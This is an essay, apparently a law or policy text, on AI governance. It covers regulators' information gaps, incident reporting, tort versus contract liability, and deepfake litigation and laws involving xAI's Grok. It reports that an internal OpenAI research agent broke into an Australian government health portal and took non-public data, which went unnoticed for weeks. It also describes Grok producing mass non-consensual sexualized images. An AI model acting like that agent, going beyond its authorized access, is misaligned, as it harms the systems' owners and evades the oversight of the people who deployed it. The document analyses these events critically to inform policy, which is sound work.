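Officials often cannot tell how risky a use of AI is. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect regulators to know much less than leading AI companies and to have less technical skill. Under private terms, a developer may never have to show officials the tests behind its safety conditions. Under a statutory license, officials would have to set the fee, and they would rely mainly on evidence from developers, who gain by overstating the risk, and customers, who gain by understating it. Under direct regulation, officials may write rules only for the dangers they have heard about.

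A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how long officials can remain unaware. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance program, runs the portal.

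OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia's address for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that staff found the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

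| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of OpenAI's own agents |
| From OpenAI's record until its email | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 days | Better procedures inside the government |

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the 29 days after discovery. It might even lengthen the 54 days before discovery, because a company could avoid having to report by not looking for incidents. A legislature could start the clock when the company should have discovered the incident, but officials would then need to know what reasonable monitoring looks like.

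The direct harm was small. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and that the deputy prime minister described the data as "not particularly sensitive". But the government had to rely on OpenAI, the company responsible for the breach, to explain what had happened. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22, twelve days after its email.

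An acceptable use policy could not have helped, because it binds customers and the agent was working for OpenAI itself. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for its response. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, covering "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents.

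### People who never learn what harmed them

Services Australia at least received an email, but someone whose bank password a thief steals with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, let alone which company's model it was. Private terms don't help, because developers have no contract with the victim and usually no reason to warn her. Under a statutory license, the notice would go to the model's owner, as a band notifies the songwriter when it records a cover, and not to the victim. A compensation fund would pay only people who knew they had a claim.

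Regulation has a clear advantage here because an inspector can find a fault that no victim has noticed, but it loses that advantage if the agency waits for complaints. Suppose a model misreads 1,000 scans and one patient in 50 finds out and complains. The agency receives 20 complaints, perhaps spread over several years and several hospitals, and may conclude that the fault is rare.

### What only the user knows

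Two people may ask a model the same question about a toxic chemical, one to teach a class and the other to poison someone. Private terms let the developer forbid the second use, but it sees identical requests and has to guess which user is which. Anthropic was in a harder position with the Pentagon because it could not see the requests.

Guessing which users mean harm produces many mistakes when few of them do. Suppose a million people ask about dangerous chemicals and 100 of them are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 95 malicious users and 9,999 innocent ones. Closing all the flagged accounts would be unfair, and reviewing them would be expensive. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services use automated filters without explaining how they work, and that only four of the companies offer human involvement in decisions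 to suspend or terminate an account.

A statutory license with a flat fee would attract the businesses most likely to cause harm, because they would pay no more than businesses with safe uses. The license could require users to state their purpose, but dishonest users would lie.

Officials cannot be sure what a user intends either, but they have stronger tools than a developer, including search warrants, checks on professional qualifications and punishment for false statements. A user who lies to a developer usually risks only losing his account. However, the law's tools work mostly after the fact, so they are better suited to harms a court can still remedy than to a catastrophe.

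### Four remedies, as law and as contract

The usual remedies are disclosure duties, incident reporting, outside testing and whistleblower protection. A legislature can impose each of them, and private parties can write them into contracts.

| Remedy | As law | As a contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer must publish its test results | The developer gives a customer its results and vouches for them |
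| Incident reporting | The developer must tell an agency by a deadline | The developer and customer agree to notify each other |
| Outside testing | An agency can demand access and penalize refusal | The developer chooses the testers and sets their terms |
| Whistleblower protection | Employers may not punish staff who report dangers | The employer promises not to punish them |

Disclosure by contract can be more useful to the customer, because a hospital, for example, can ask specifically about children's scans. A public duty to disclose also informs people with no contract, such as journalists and researchers, who may warn others. But publishing the details of a weakness can help attackers, so a legislature may want the most sensitive results to go only to officials.

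Contracts can also block incident reports. Pandit and colleagues found that Mistral, a French developer, forbids customers to report a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI laws require it. The clause has no separate rule for individual consumers. A customer who volunteered a warning might therefore be breaking the contract. A court could refuse to enforce the clause, but a cautious customer may not want to rely on that. A statute could settle the matter by protecting every good-faith report.

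Australia plans to put several of these remedies into law. On November 10, 2026, the government announced a dedicated AI regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted the recommendations of its rapid review, which suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Parliament has not yet passed these measures.

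The proposed crime could discourage developers from looking for risks, much as Ramakrishnan warned that lawsuits do. The law could address this, as van der Merwe and colleagues suggest, by treating a company's records of the risks it has investigated as evidence of care.

Contracts create a more immediate problem for testers. Every service that Pandit and colleagues studied, except Google's, forbids jailbreaking and reverse engineering, but testing safeguards requires trying to get past them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) raises the related concern that companies' terms may restrict research on how AI affects society. A developer can grant exceptions, but it then chooses who examines it and can withdraw permission after an unwelcome result. Deep access helped outside reviewers find gaps in one developer's monitoring of its own AI agents. But legal rights of access will achieve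 little without competent testers, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government expects to find them.

Employees often know about a danger before testers do. An employer's promise not to punish them for reporting it offers some protection, but an employee who relies on that promise may have to sue after losing her job. A statute can add penalties for retaliation and a confidential channel to a regulator, and it can void confidentiality clauses that would keep her quiet.

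### Knowing a risk and bearing it

Supporters of private terms can argue the opposite, that if developers know the most about their models, they should write the safety conditions, and officials who know less will only get in the way. This argument is serious because knowledge of the risk is one of Shavell's four factors for choosing between damages and regulation, and because a developer can change its policy the day it discovers a new danger.

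The argument assumes developers know more than they do. OpenAI may have taken almost eight weeks to find out what its own agent had done. Competition can also leave the decision to the company that is most mistaken about the risk. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, and each will release its model only if it believes the chance is below 1%. Their estimates are 0.8%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.2%. These are right on average, but only the developer that most underestimated the risk releases its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overvalued the prize.

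The larger weakness is that a developer can know exactly how dangerous a use is and allow it anyway, because someone else will suffer the harm. Suppose three uses of a model are each worth $20,000 to the developer and its customer, and their expected harm to strangers is $10,000, $50,000 and $90,000. The developer and customer know these figures but expect to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business. They profit from all three uses and go ahead with them, at a net loss to society of $90,000. An official who knows only that the average harm is $50,000 would ban all three and avoid that loss, despite knowing less than the developer.

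The official does not always do better. If the harms were a tenth as large, all three uses would be worth allowing, and the ban would waste $45,000. Private terms also work well if the developer and its customer bear the harm themselves, as when a coding tool deletes the customer's files. Both want to avoid the loss, so they can use the developer's knowledge to prevent it.

With the original figures, the best result is to allow only the first use, for a gain of $10,000. Making the developer pay for all the harm would achieve this, if victims sued and courts did not misjudge the damages too badly. A reporting duty could also achieve it, because an official who had the developer's three figures could allow the first use and ban the others. But the developer would then have a reason to report $10,000 for all three, and the official would need an outside tester or a worried employee to discover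 that this was false.

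## People who never agreed: deepfake victims and AI contracts

A developer and a customer can both profit from a deal that leaves people worse off overall, as long as most of the harm falls on somebody else. Economists call such harm an externality. Suppose a use of an image model is worth 100 to the user, costs the developer 20 to supply and harms a stranger by 120. If the user pays the developer 60, the user and the developer each gain 40 and the stranger loses 120, a net loss of 40.

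| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| User (gets 100, pays 60) | +40 |
| Developer (gets 60, spends 20) | +40 |
| Stranger | −120 |
| Everyone together | −40 |

The user and the developer sign because together they gain 80. A different price would split the 80 differently, but the stranger would still lose 120. She would pay more than 80 to prevent the deal, if she knew about it and had the money.

A right to damages helps the victim only if she is likely to collect. Suppose the contract harms her by 120 and gains its two parties 80 between them. If she is certain to win 120 in court, they expect to lose 40 and don't sign. If she might not win, damages of 120 deter them only when her chance of winning is above two thirds. If her chance is one in ten, they expect to pay 12 and keep 68, and a court would have to award more than 800 to stop them.

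It also matters whom she can sue. If she can sue only the user and he owns 30, he and the developer together can never lose more than 30, so their deal goes ahead even if she always wins. If she can sue the developer as well, they are liable for the full 120. An indemnity clause, like the one xAI is using against Terry Harwood, affects only how they divide that amount.

### Three million images in eleven days

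Grok became part of X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2024. According to KQED, premium subscribers could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit an image, and Grok would post the result publicly in reply. The people now suing say users soon began asking it to remove women's clothes. A year later, image generation opened to all X users.

Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*, reports that in late December 2025 many users discovered that they could have Grok edit pictures from other people's profiles. xAI restricted the feature on January 8 and said that month that Grok's X account could no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing. But AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found that people could still get sexualized images from Grok's own website and from Grok Imagine, its image and video generator.

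The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images from December 29 to January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

These estimates count all the sexualized images Grok made, whether or not anyone consented. The group's examples include girls in very small bikinis, so "sexualized" covers more than nudity. Lawyers for the plaintiffs in California refer to hundreds of thousands of images. The two figures may not conflict, because if nine in ten of the Center's images showed consenting adults or nobody real, 300,000 would remain, or more than 27,000 a day.

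Many of the users were probably joining in a craze and didn't value each picture much. If a picture is worth 1 to the user and developer together and does 120 in harm, a greater than 1 in 120 chance of paying damages should be enough to stop it. People don't do this calculation before typing a prompt, but given how many images they made, few seem to have expected to pay anything. xAI doesn't seem to have expected a large bill either, since it left the feature open to everyone for weeks.

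### Why she cannot enforce the ban

A woman undressed in a deepfake may be unable to enforce xAI's contractual ban on undressing real people. Under the doctrine of privity, a contract binds only the people who made it, and generally only they can enforce it.

American courts let some outsiders, called third-party beneficiaries, enforce other people's contracts. In *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859), Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised to pay it to Lawrence, to whom Holly owed the same amount. Fox didn't pay, and New York's highest court let Lawrence sue him. Courts now ask whether the parties meant to give the outsider a right or whether she would merely have gained from the deal. If your neighbor hires a gardener who never turns up, you can't sue the gardener, even if the work would have improved your view.

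The woman can argue that a ban on digitally undressing real people is meant to protect them. The company can answer that it wrote the ban to protect itself from lawsuits and bad publicity, and that any benefit to her is incidental. Both arguments are plausible, and many companies settle the matter in advance by stating in their terms that outsiders have no rights under them.

Courts are also reluctant to find that a company has made itself liable to the general public. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a warehouse burned down after a water company failed to supply the hydrants as it had promised the city. The same New York court would not let the warehouse's owner sue on that promise. Anyone with a photograph online could claim to benefit from a ban on deepfakes, a larger group than the residents of one city.

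Even if she won this argument, she could sue the user for breaking his promise, if she could find him, but she would have no contract claim against the company whose model made the picture. The user promised the company that he would not undress anyone. The company did not promise him that it would stop other users, and its policy says only that they may lose their accounts.

### Ashley St. Clair's two lawsuits

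The terms probably gave victims no right to enforce the ban, but xAI has used terms of service against people who say they are victims. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, says that X users had Grok turn pictures from her profile into sexualized images, some showing her as a minor. Her lawyers sued xAI in a New York state court on January 15, 2026, and the case moved to federal court almost immediately, according to C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026).

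xAI promptly sued her in Texas for bringing her case in New York. The terms require users to bring disputes in Texas, in what lawyers call a forum selection clause. Court records list the same quarrel under two different headings. Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026) shows her suit as a personal injury case, and Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) shows the company's suit as a contract case.

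The company could argue that she had accepted its terms by having an X account. According to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, it could also argue that she had accepted them by asking Grok to remove the images. xAI had updated the terms the day after she gave notice that she would sue. If the second argument works, a woman who tries to get a picture taken down quickly by asking the chatbot that made it may lose her choice of court.

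St. Clair replied that X's terms do not apply because she is suing over images of her that other people made with Grok, not over her own use of the platform. Her lawyers called the Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying".

X has a reasonable case for such clauses in general. A forum clause decides where a dispute is heard, not who wins. A judge in Texas can award damages too, and a business with customers everywhere may want its lawsuits in one place. X had also moved its clause from California to Texas in November 2024, well before this episode, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) explains. But the federal district it chose does not include Bastrop, where X has its headquarters. The law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that the choice was "a form of judge shopping".

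So far the New York court has mostly sided with xAI on where the case belongs. In January Judge Andrew Carter denied St. Clair's request for emergency relief but told the company to explain why he should not grant an injunction later (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal*, 2026). On July 8 a New York federal judge refused to delay the transfer of her suit to Texas because she had not shown that her appeals court petition was likely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026).

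In Texas, xAI asked the court in August to let its contract suit continue (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). The court was still issuing orders in that suit on October 20 (Goldman 2026, *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*). Nine months after St. Clair went to court over the images, much of the litigation had been about the terms of service.

This is consistent with contract law, because the company had made St. Clair no promises about what strangers could do with her photographs. But as a result, a victim with an X account can be worse off in court than one without. An account holder also has more to lose outside court. After St. Clair spoke out, she lost her verified status on X and the share of advertising revenue that came with it.

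### Four plaintiffs in San José

A second case involves a person whom the terms cannot easily reach. On January 23 a woman in South Carolina sued xAI as Jane Doe in federal court in San José. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in a sexualized image without consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. She had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next day she found that Grok had turned it into a bikini picture and posted that publicly. The picture stayed up for three days, and she missed work while trying to get it removed.

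Three more people have since joined her. A woman in Ohio says that Grok posted at least six altered images of her over two days. A man in New Jersey found two made from a shirtless picture of himself. Both of them and the first plaintiff are X users who reported the images to the platform. The fourth plaintiff, South Carolina Roe, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. She learned that police had arrested him in February. Nobody alleges that she used X, and the images did not appear there.

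xAI's argument for moving the case to Texas rested on the "Got it" clicks that it says bound the three users to X's terms. Those clicks do nothing to bind Roe. If the judge had accepted the argument and applied the clause user by user, three of the plaintiffs would have gone to Texas while the fourth stayed in California, though all four complain about the same model. The proposed class would have divided in the same way, according to who had opened an account on a social network.

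On September 28 the judge refused to transfer or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI had wanted the case paused while related criminal proceedings went ahead. The ruling keeps the case in California, but it doesn't decide whether xAI owes anyone money, and no court has yet certified the class.

The plaintiffs also won the right to remain anonymous. xAI had tried to make them identify themselves, but in July the judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Forcing them to use their real names would have permanently linked those names to the images they were suing over, and might have discouraged other victims from suing.

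Two other October rulings show that the contract argument remains uncertain even for people who use these services. In a dispute over subscriptions, a federal court in California again found the notice of terms on Grok's sign-up page too inconspicuous to bind a user. A week earlier, a New York judge had enforced X's Texas clause against a man who had clicked "Got it" and was representing himself. Goldman doubts that clicking the button signals agreement, and suspects that a competent lawyer might have won the case.

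### Suing the company that made the model

Tort law lets a person sue someone she has no contract with. It usually protects her through a liability rule, under which a court sets damages after the harm. An injunction is closer to a property rule, and St. Clair has asked for one that would stop Grok from generating harmful images of her. Her lawyer told Ars Technica that it is hard to force a company to change its product through a lawsuit. She therefore also claims that Grok is a public nuisance, a tort that can support an order to prevent harm to the public as well as to her.

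The state can sue too, as two attorneys general did in November over Grok's images (AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026)), but a victim who wants compensation will usually need to bring her own claim.

Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, argue that the victim should sue the company that made the model. Users are hard to identify and usually have too little money to pay, and in the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post on them. The model's maker, they argue, has money, profits from the technology and is in the best position to add safeguards.

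They propose treating the model as a product and the missing safeguards as a design defect. A company could avoid liability by making sure its product cannot be used to create sexual deepfakes of identifiable people easily, anonymously and untraceably. Tracing would help victims directly, because a woman who finds a fake picture of herself on a website may not know which model made it.

In the example at the start of this section, suing the developer instead of the user raises the defendant's liability from 30 to the full 120. It should also raise the victim's chance of collecting, because a company with a known address is easier to find than an anonymous user. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would also let courts take the developer's profit from the images. That would help when a victim's loss is hard to value, but it would be a weak deterrent if few victims sue. A developer that makes 40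 from a deal and has a one in ten chance of having to give it up still expects to keep 36.

They go too far in calling suits against users bound to fail. Police identified the accused men in several Grok cases, although a man in prison may still be unable to pay. Their claim that Section 230 does not protect AI developers is stronger for Grok than for many other tools. According to the plaintiffs, Grok both made the pictures and posted them, so it is hard to argue that only a user published them. xAI could reply that a user requested each picture and often supplied the photograph.

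Another difficulty is whether a model is a product. Ramakrishnan lists several situations that product liability may not cover well, such as when developers release models openly or use them only inside their own companies. He prefers to rely on negligence, which covers careless conduct of any kind.

### What a careful developer would still owe

When the alleged defect is a missing safeguard, the two approaches are more similar than many people think. Since 1998 an influential guide to American tort law has used a "risk-utility" test for design defects, as Ball explains in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The court weighs a design's risk against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. Under strict liability, which many people associate with product liability, the manufacturer would pay even if it was careful.

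Suppose an image tool without safeguards would produce 100,000 sexual deepfakes a year, each doing $1,000 of harm. One filter costs $5 million and stops 90% of them, which prevents $90 million of harm. A second filter costs $8 million and stops half of the remaining 10,000, which prevents only $5 million of harm. A careful developer buys only the first filter.

Under negligence, that developer owes nothing for the 10,000 images that get through, and the people in them bear $10 million of harm. Under strict liability it pays the $10 million, but it still would not buy the second filter, which costs $8 million and would save it $5 million in damages. Both rules therefore lead to the same precautions, but under negligence the victims bear the remaining loss.

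Ramakrishnan's case for negligence depends partly on benefits that a developer cannot charge for. Suppose the tool earns its developer $6 million a year after the cost of the first filter, gives other people $30 million of benefits beyond what they pay, and still causes $10 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $4 million a year and close the tool, even though its benefits total $36 million. Under negligence, the developer would keep it open.

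The obvious reply is that the developer could raise its price. If the $30 million goes to paying customers, they could easily cover another $4 million, and the women in the pictures would not have to subsidize them. The argument is stronger when the benefits spread to people the developer cannot charge, as they might with a model that scientists use to find new drugs. An image editor's benefits probably go mostly to the people who use it.

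The choice between the two rules may not matter much to the people Grok depicted in January. If xAI could have blocked most of the images cheaply, it was careless and would be liable under either rule. xAI restricted the feature within days of the outcry, which suggests that it could have acted sooner, although a court would need evidence of what the restriction cost and how well it worked.

In negligence cases, courts have also traditionally been wary of compensating emotional distress without physical injury, and much of the harm from a deepfake is of that kind. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a person does in committing a serious wrong. Making and publishing a sexual picture of a stranger seems to qualify.

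He would also make carelessness easier to prove. A plaintiff normally has to show what the developer did wrong, and the evidence is in the developer's files. Under his "malfunction" doctrine, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort. xAI could argue that Grok did not malfunction, because it made the picture a user asked for. But an illustrator who drew and published a naked picture of a stranger could not escape blame because a customer ordered it.

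### Contracts that pay strangers

Ball would rather rely on contracts. In the same Hyperdimensional essay, he suggests that AI agents could negotiate terms for each commercial use of an AI system, with more generous protection for a florist than for a hospital. The terms could include compensation for third parties. Developers that took part would get a shield against tort claims, and legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance. He says the scheme probably would not cover catastrophes, such as a pandemic that began with a drug company's AI research.

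He has a good reason to look for an alternative to tort. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, a few plaintiffs win large sums while others get nothing, and many states cap damages. A customer with a written guarantee knows much better what it will receive.

A reader points out in a reply below the essay that this does not settle what a careless developer owes someone it has no contract with. That person has no duty to make one, and the terms she would accept depend on what she could claim without it. If the law gives her nothing, that is also a decision about who should bear the loss, and the reader calls it inefficient because the developer could have spent more on safety and she could not.

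The 100/20/120 example shows why the developer and user would not protect her in their contract. A clause promising the stranger 120 would turn their joint gain of 80 into a loss of 40, so they would leave it out unless the law made them liable anyway. Ball's shield would reduce her chance of winning damages from the developer to zero, and the deal would go ahead.

Contracts can protect strangers when a statute sets their terms. Most American states require drivers to buy insurance that pays the people they injure, who never signed the policy. A legislature could similarly require companies that sell image models to carry insurance for the people depicted. The insurer would then have a reason to check the filters, and a victim could collect without finding the user who made the image. But policies have limits and exclusions, so she would still need the right to sue the developer for whatever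 the insurance did not cover. Ball's liability shield would take that right away.

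## Deepfake laws compared: bans, removal duties and rights in one's likeness

Compulsory insurance would pay people only after somebody had made deepfakes of them. Legislatures have mostly tried other methods. Some ban the tools, some make websites remove deepfakes, some let victims sue, and some would give everyone a right in their own voice and appearance. The laws also differ in whether the person depicted can waive their protection.

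| Law or bill | Main effect | Status | Does an adult's consent make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification | Bars companies from supplying the tools | Began to apply on December 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Minnesota's ban | Bars services from letting users nudify photographs | Took effect on August 1, 2026; on hold since October 2 while xAI appeals | No |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (U.S.) | Makes platforms remove intimate images on request | Removal duty began on May 19, 2026 | Yes |
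| DEFIANCE Act (U.S.) | Would let victims sue people who make or share the images | Senate passed it in January 2026 | Yes |
| NO FAKES Act (U.S.) | Would let people control and license digital copies of themselves | Sponsors reintroduced it in May 2026 | Yes |
| Denmark's copyright amendment | Would let people object to realistic imitations of themselves | Government proposal from 2025 | Yes |

### Two bans on the tool

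The EU and Minnesota both target companies that supply nudification tools. Under the EU rule, an adult's consent makes the image lawful, and a company that supplies a general image model complies if its safeguards are reasonable and adequate. Neither consent nor such safeguards would help a company in Minnesota.

The Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology* bars anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app or program from letting a user nudify a picture. Nudifying means altering or generating an image so that it realistically shows an intimate part that the original photograph of an identifiable person did not. The person photographed can neither give nor sell the service permission to do this, so the ban is an inalienability rule.

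The law exempts tools that require "technical skill" from the user, meaning substantial skill and judgment in shaping the result. The ban therefore covers a chatbot that needs only a one-sentence prompt, but not software that takes a retoucher an afternoon of careful work.

Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to organizations that help crime victims. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. She can file in the county where she lives, which might help if her social network's terms require disputes to be heard in Texas, although the law does not expressly override such terms.

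### xAI's case against Minnesota

Only one legislator in either chamber voted against the bill. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment by banning lawful pictures along with abusive ones. Much of the dispute concerns the law's definition of an intimate part, which Minnesota took from its criminal law on sexual assault. The definition includes the buttocks, inner thigh and breast, without distinguishing men from women. xAI fears that the law could therefore cover pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. One of its examples is an image of J.B. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, and Chris Christie, who once governed New Jersey, as sumo wrestlers, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

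xAI also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 banned images would owe $50 billion. The multiplication is right, but $500,000 is the most a court can impose for each violation, and the law sets no minimum. At $500 an image, the same business would owe $50 million. A high maximum also has an economic purpose, because the state will never find most of the images. If it proves one violation in 1,000, even the maximum comes to an expected $500 per image. Still, a company cannot tell in advance which figure a court will choose, and good but imperfect filters would give it no defense.

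If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts normally require the state to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. The test is easier if the law burdens speech only incidentally.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state argued that the ban concerns what a tool can do, not what anyone wants to express. It also argued that the speech, if there is any, belongs to Grok's users, and that xAI cannot speak for them because its own acceptable use policy forbids what they want to do.

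The state's claim that the ban has nothing to do with content seems strained, because whether a tool breaks the law depends on what the picture shows. The state has a better argument that xAI hasn't shown enough to strike down the law. xAI is challenging the whole law, so it has to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the legitimate ones. It gave a handful of examples of lawful uses but no estimate of how common they are, while its own complaint mentions more than 70,000 reports of suspected child abuse material in 2026.

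If the courts apply strict scrutiny, xAI could point to the EU's ban as a less restrictive law with the same aim, since it allows for consent and reasonable safeguards. Minnesota would then have to show that such a law would protect people less effectively. It has some evidence from a study that RAINN, an organization that works against sexual violence, described to legislators. Fewer than half of the "nudify" apps in the study even asked whether the person depicted had consented.

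Judge Donovan Frank has not decided any of these questions. On September 4 he ruled only on whether to suspend the law during the lawsuit, and he refused. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that winning the case later could not repair. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and Frank reasoned that a company facing serious harm would have acted sooner. He left the First Amendment question open, according to *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (MLex, 2026). Days later he also declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, as *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during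 appeal* (Miller, 2026) reports.

On October 2, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold, which Frank had declined to do, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)).

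The order is hard to reconcile with the same court's decision in February not to block Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The state had cited that case to show that even people with free speech claims must prove irreparable harm. But the election law forbids only deepfakes distributed near an election without the depicted person's consent, so the judges may have seen the nudification ban as a broader restriction. The order gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges doubted the law itself, disagreed with Frank about the delay or worried about the penalties.

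The pause may also not protect companies other than xAI. According to Frank's *Order* of July 31 (2026), xAI asked the court in its original motion to bar enforcement against xAI.

### Taking pictures down and suing afterward

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act applies later, once someone has published an image. The Act criminalizes publishing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-made one, and requires platforms to set up a procedure for removing such images. The duty on platforms began on May 19, 2026, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Platforms have 48 hours to act on a valid request.

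A removal duty does not depend on the platform's terms of service, so a woman has the same right to removal whether or not she has an account. But she first has to know that the picture exists. One woman told RAINN that a man had posted fakes of her, with her name, on several pornographic sites for more than seven months before she found out. A two-day removal deadline could not have shortened those seven months, however strictly it was enforced. Minnesota's lawyers compared relying on removal to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

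The Act can also lead cautious platforms to remove lawful pictures. A platform risks a penalty for keeping a lawful picture after a removal request but not for removing it in good faith, and the person who posted it has no formal way to contest the request.

The DEFIANCE Act would add a right to sue in federal court, mainly against the people who make, request or share the images. A victim could claim $150,000 without proving her loss, or $250,000 if the image was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Those sums would make a lawyer more willing to take her case than California's minimum of $1,500 does, but she would still need to know whom to sue. According to testimony before the Minnesota legislature, more than half of victims do not know who made the images, and a teenage defendant is unlikely to have $150,000.

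### A right that its owner can sign away

The NO FAKES Act and Denmark's proposal would cover far more than sexual pictures. The U.S. bill would generally require permission to use a realistic digital replica of a person's voice or appearance. The Danish proposal would let people object when someone shares a realistic AI imitation of them without consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after death.

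These are property rules, and their main attraction for an actor or singer is that she can trade the right. She can turn down one advertiser, charge another and let a friend use her voice for free. But she can also lose a tradable right in the small print. Suppose a social network adds a clause letting it make AI copies of its users. Someone who clicks past the notice may have granted permission without knowing it, and courts already disagree about what such a click means. Under an inalienability rule, the same clause would have no effect, even if the company explained it clearly and the user agreed willingly.

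A likeness right is therefore weakest where people give permission by accepting standard terms. The NO FAKES Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025, would limit such permission. A living person could license the right but not transfer it outright. An adult's license could last no more than ten years and would have to be in writing, signed, and reasonably specific about the intended uses. A clause permitting "any use" should fail that test, but one permitting a company to use a member's voice in advertisements for its app might pass, because it names the use and U.S. law generally accepts electronic signatures.

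Rules about a contract's form also don't give anyone bargaining power. Suppose a film studio offers a background actor $200 for a day's work, on a contract that also lets it reuse a scan of her body for ten years. She would want $5,000 for the scan, but the studio can hire someone else, and she needs the job. She signs a specific, readable contract and still gives up the rights to her scan for almost nothing. A union could negotiate a better price for all background actors. A ban on such clauses would protect her too, but it would also prevent a deal with an actor who would happily sell the same rights for $50,000.

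A simpler form of veto needs no market. *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*, from the Virgin Islands Department of Justice, describes a letter in which state and territorial attorneys general asked the company to let X users control whether Grok could edit their content. If this setting were "no" by default, it would protect even users who never read the terms, but not someone whose photograph a stranger finds elsewhere and uploads.

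### An actor, a satirist and a schoolgirl

Three cases show where each kind of rule goes wrong.

| | Minnesota's ban | EU ban | Right in one's likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor wants a nude scene made from footage of her clothed | A one-sentence AI tool may not make it | Lawful, because she consents | Lawful, because she grants a license |
| A satirist makes a realistic picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman | A one-sentence AI tool may be unable to make it lawfully | Probably outside the ban | Depends on an exception for satire |
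| A classmate makes a nude picture from a schoolgirl's photograph | The tool may not make it | The tool may not make it | Unlawful if he shares it, but he will not ask first |

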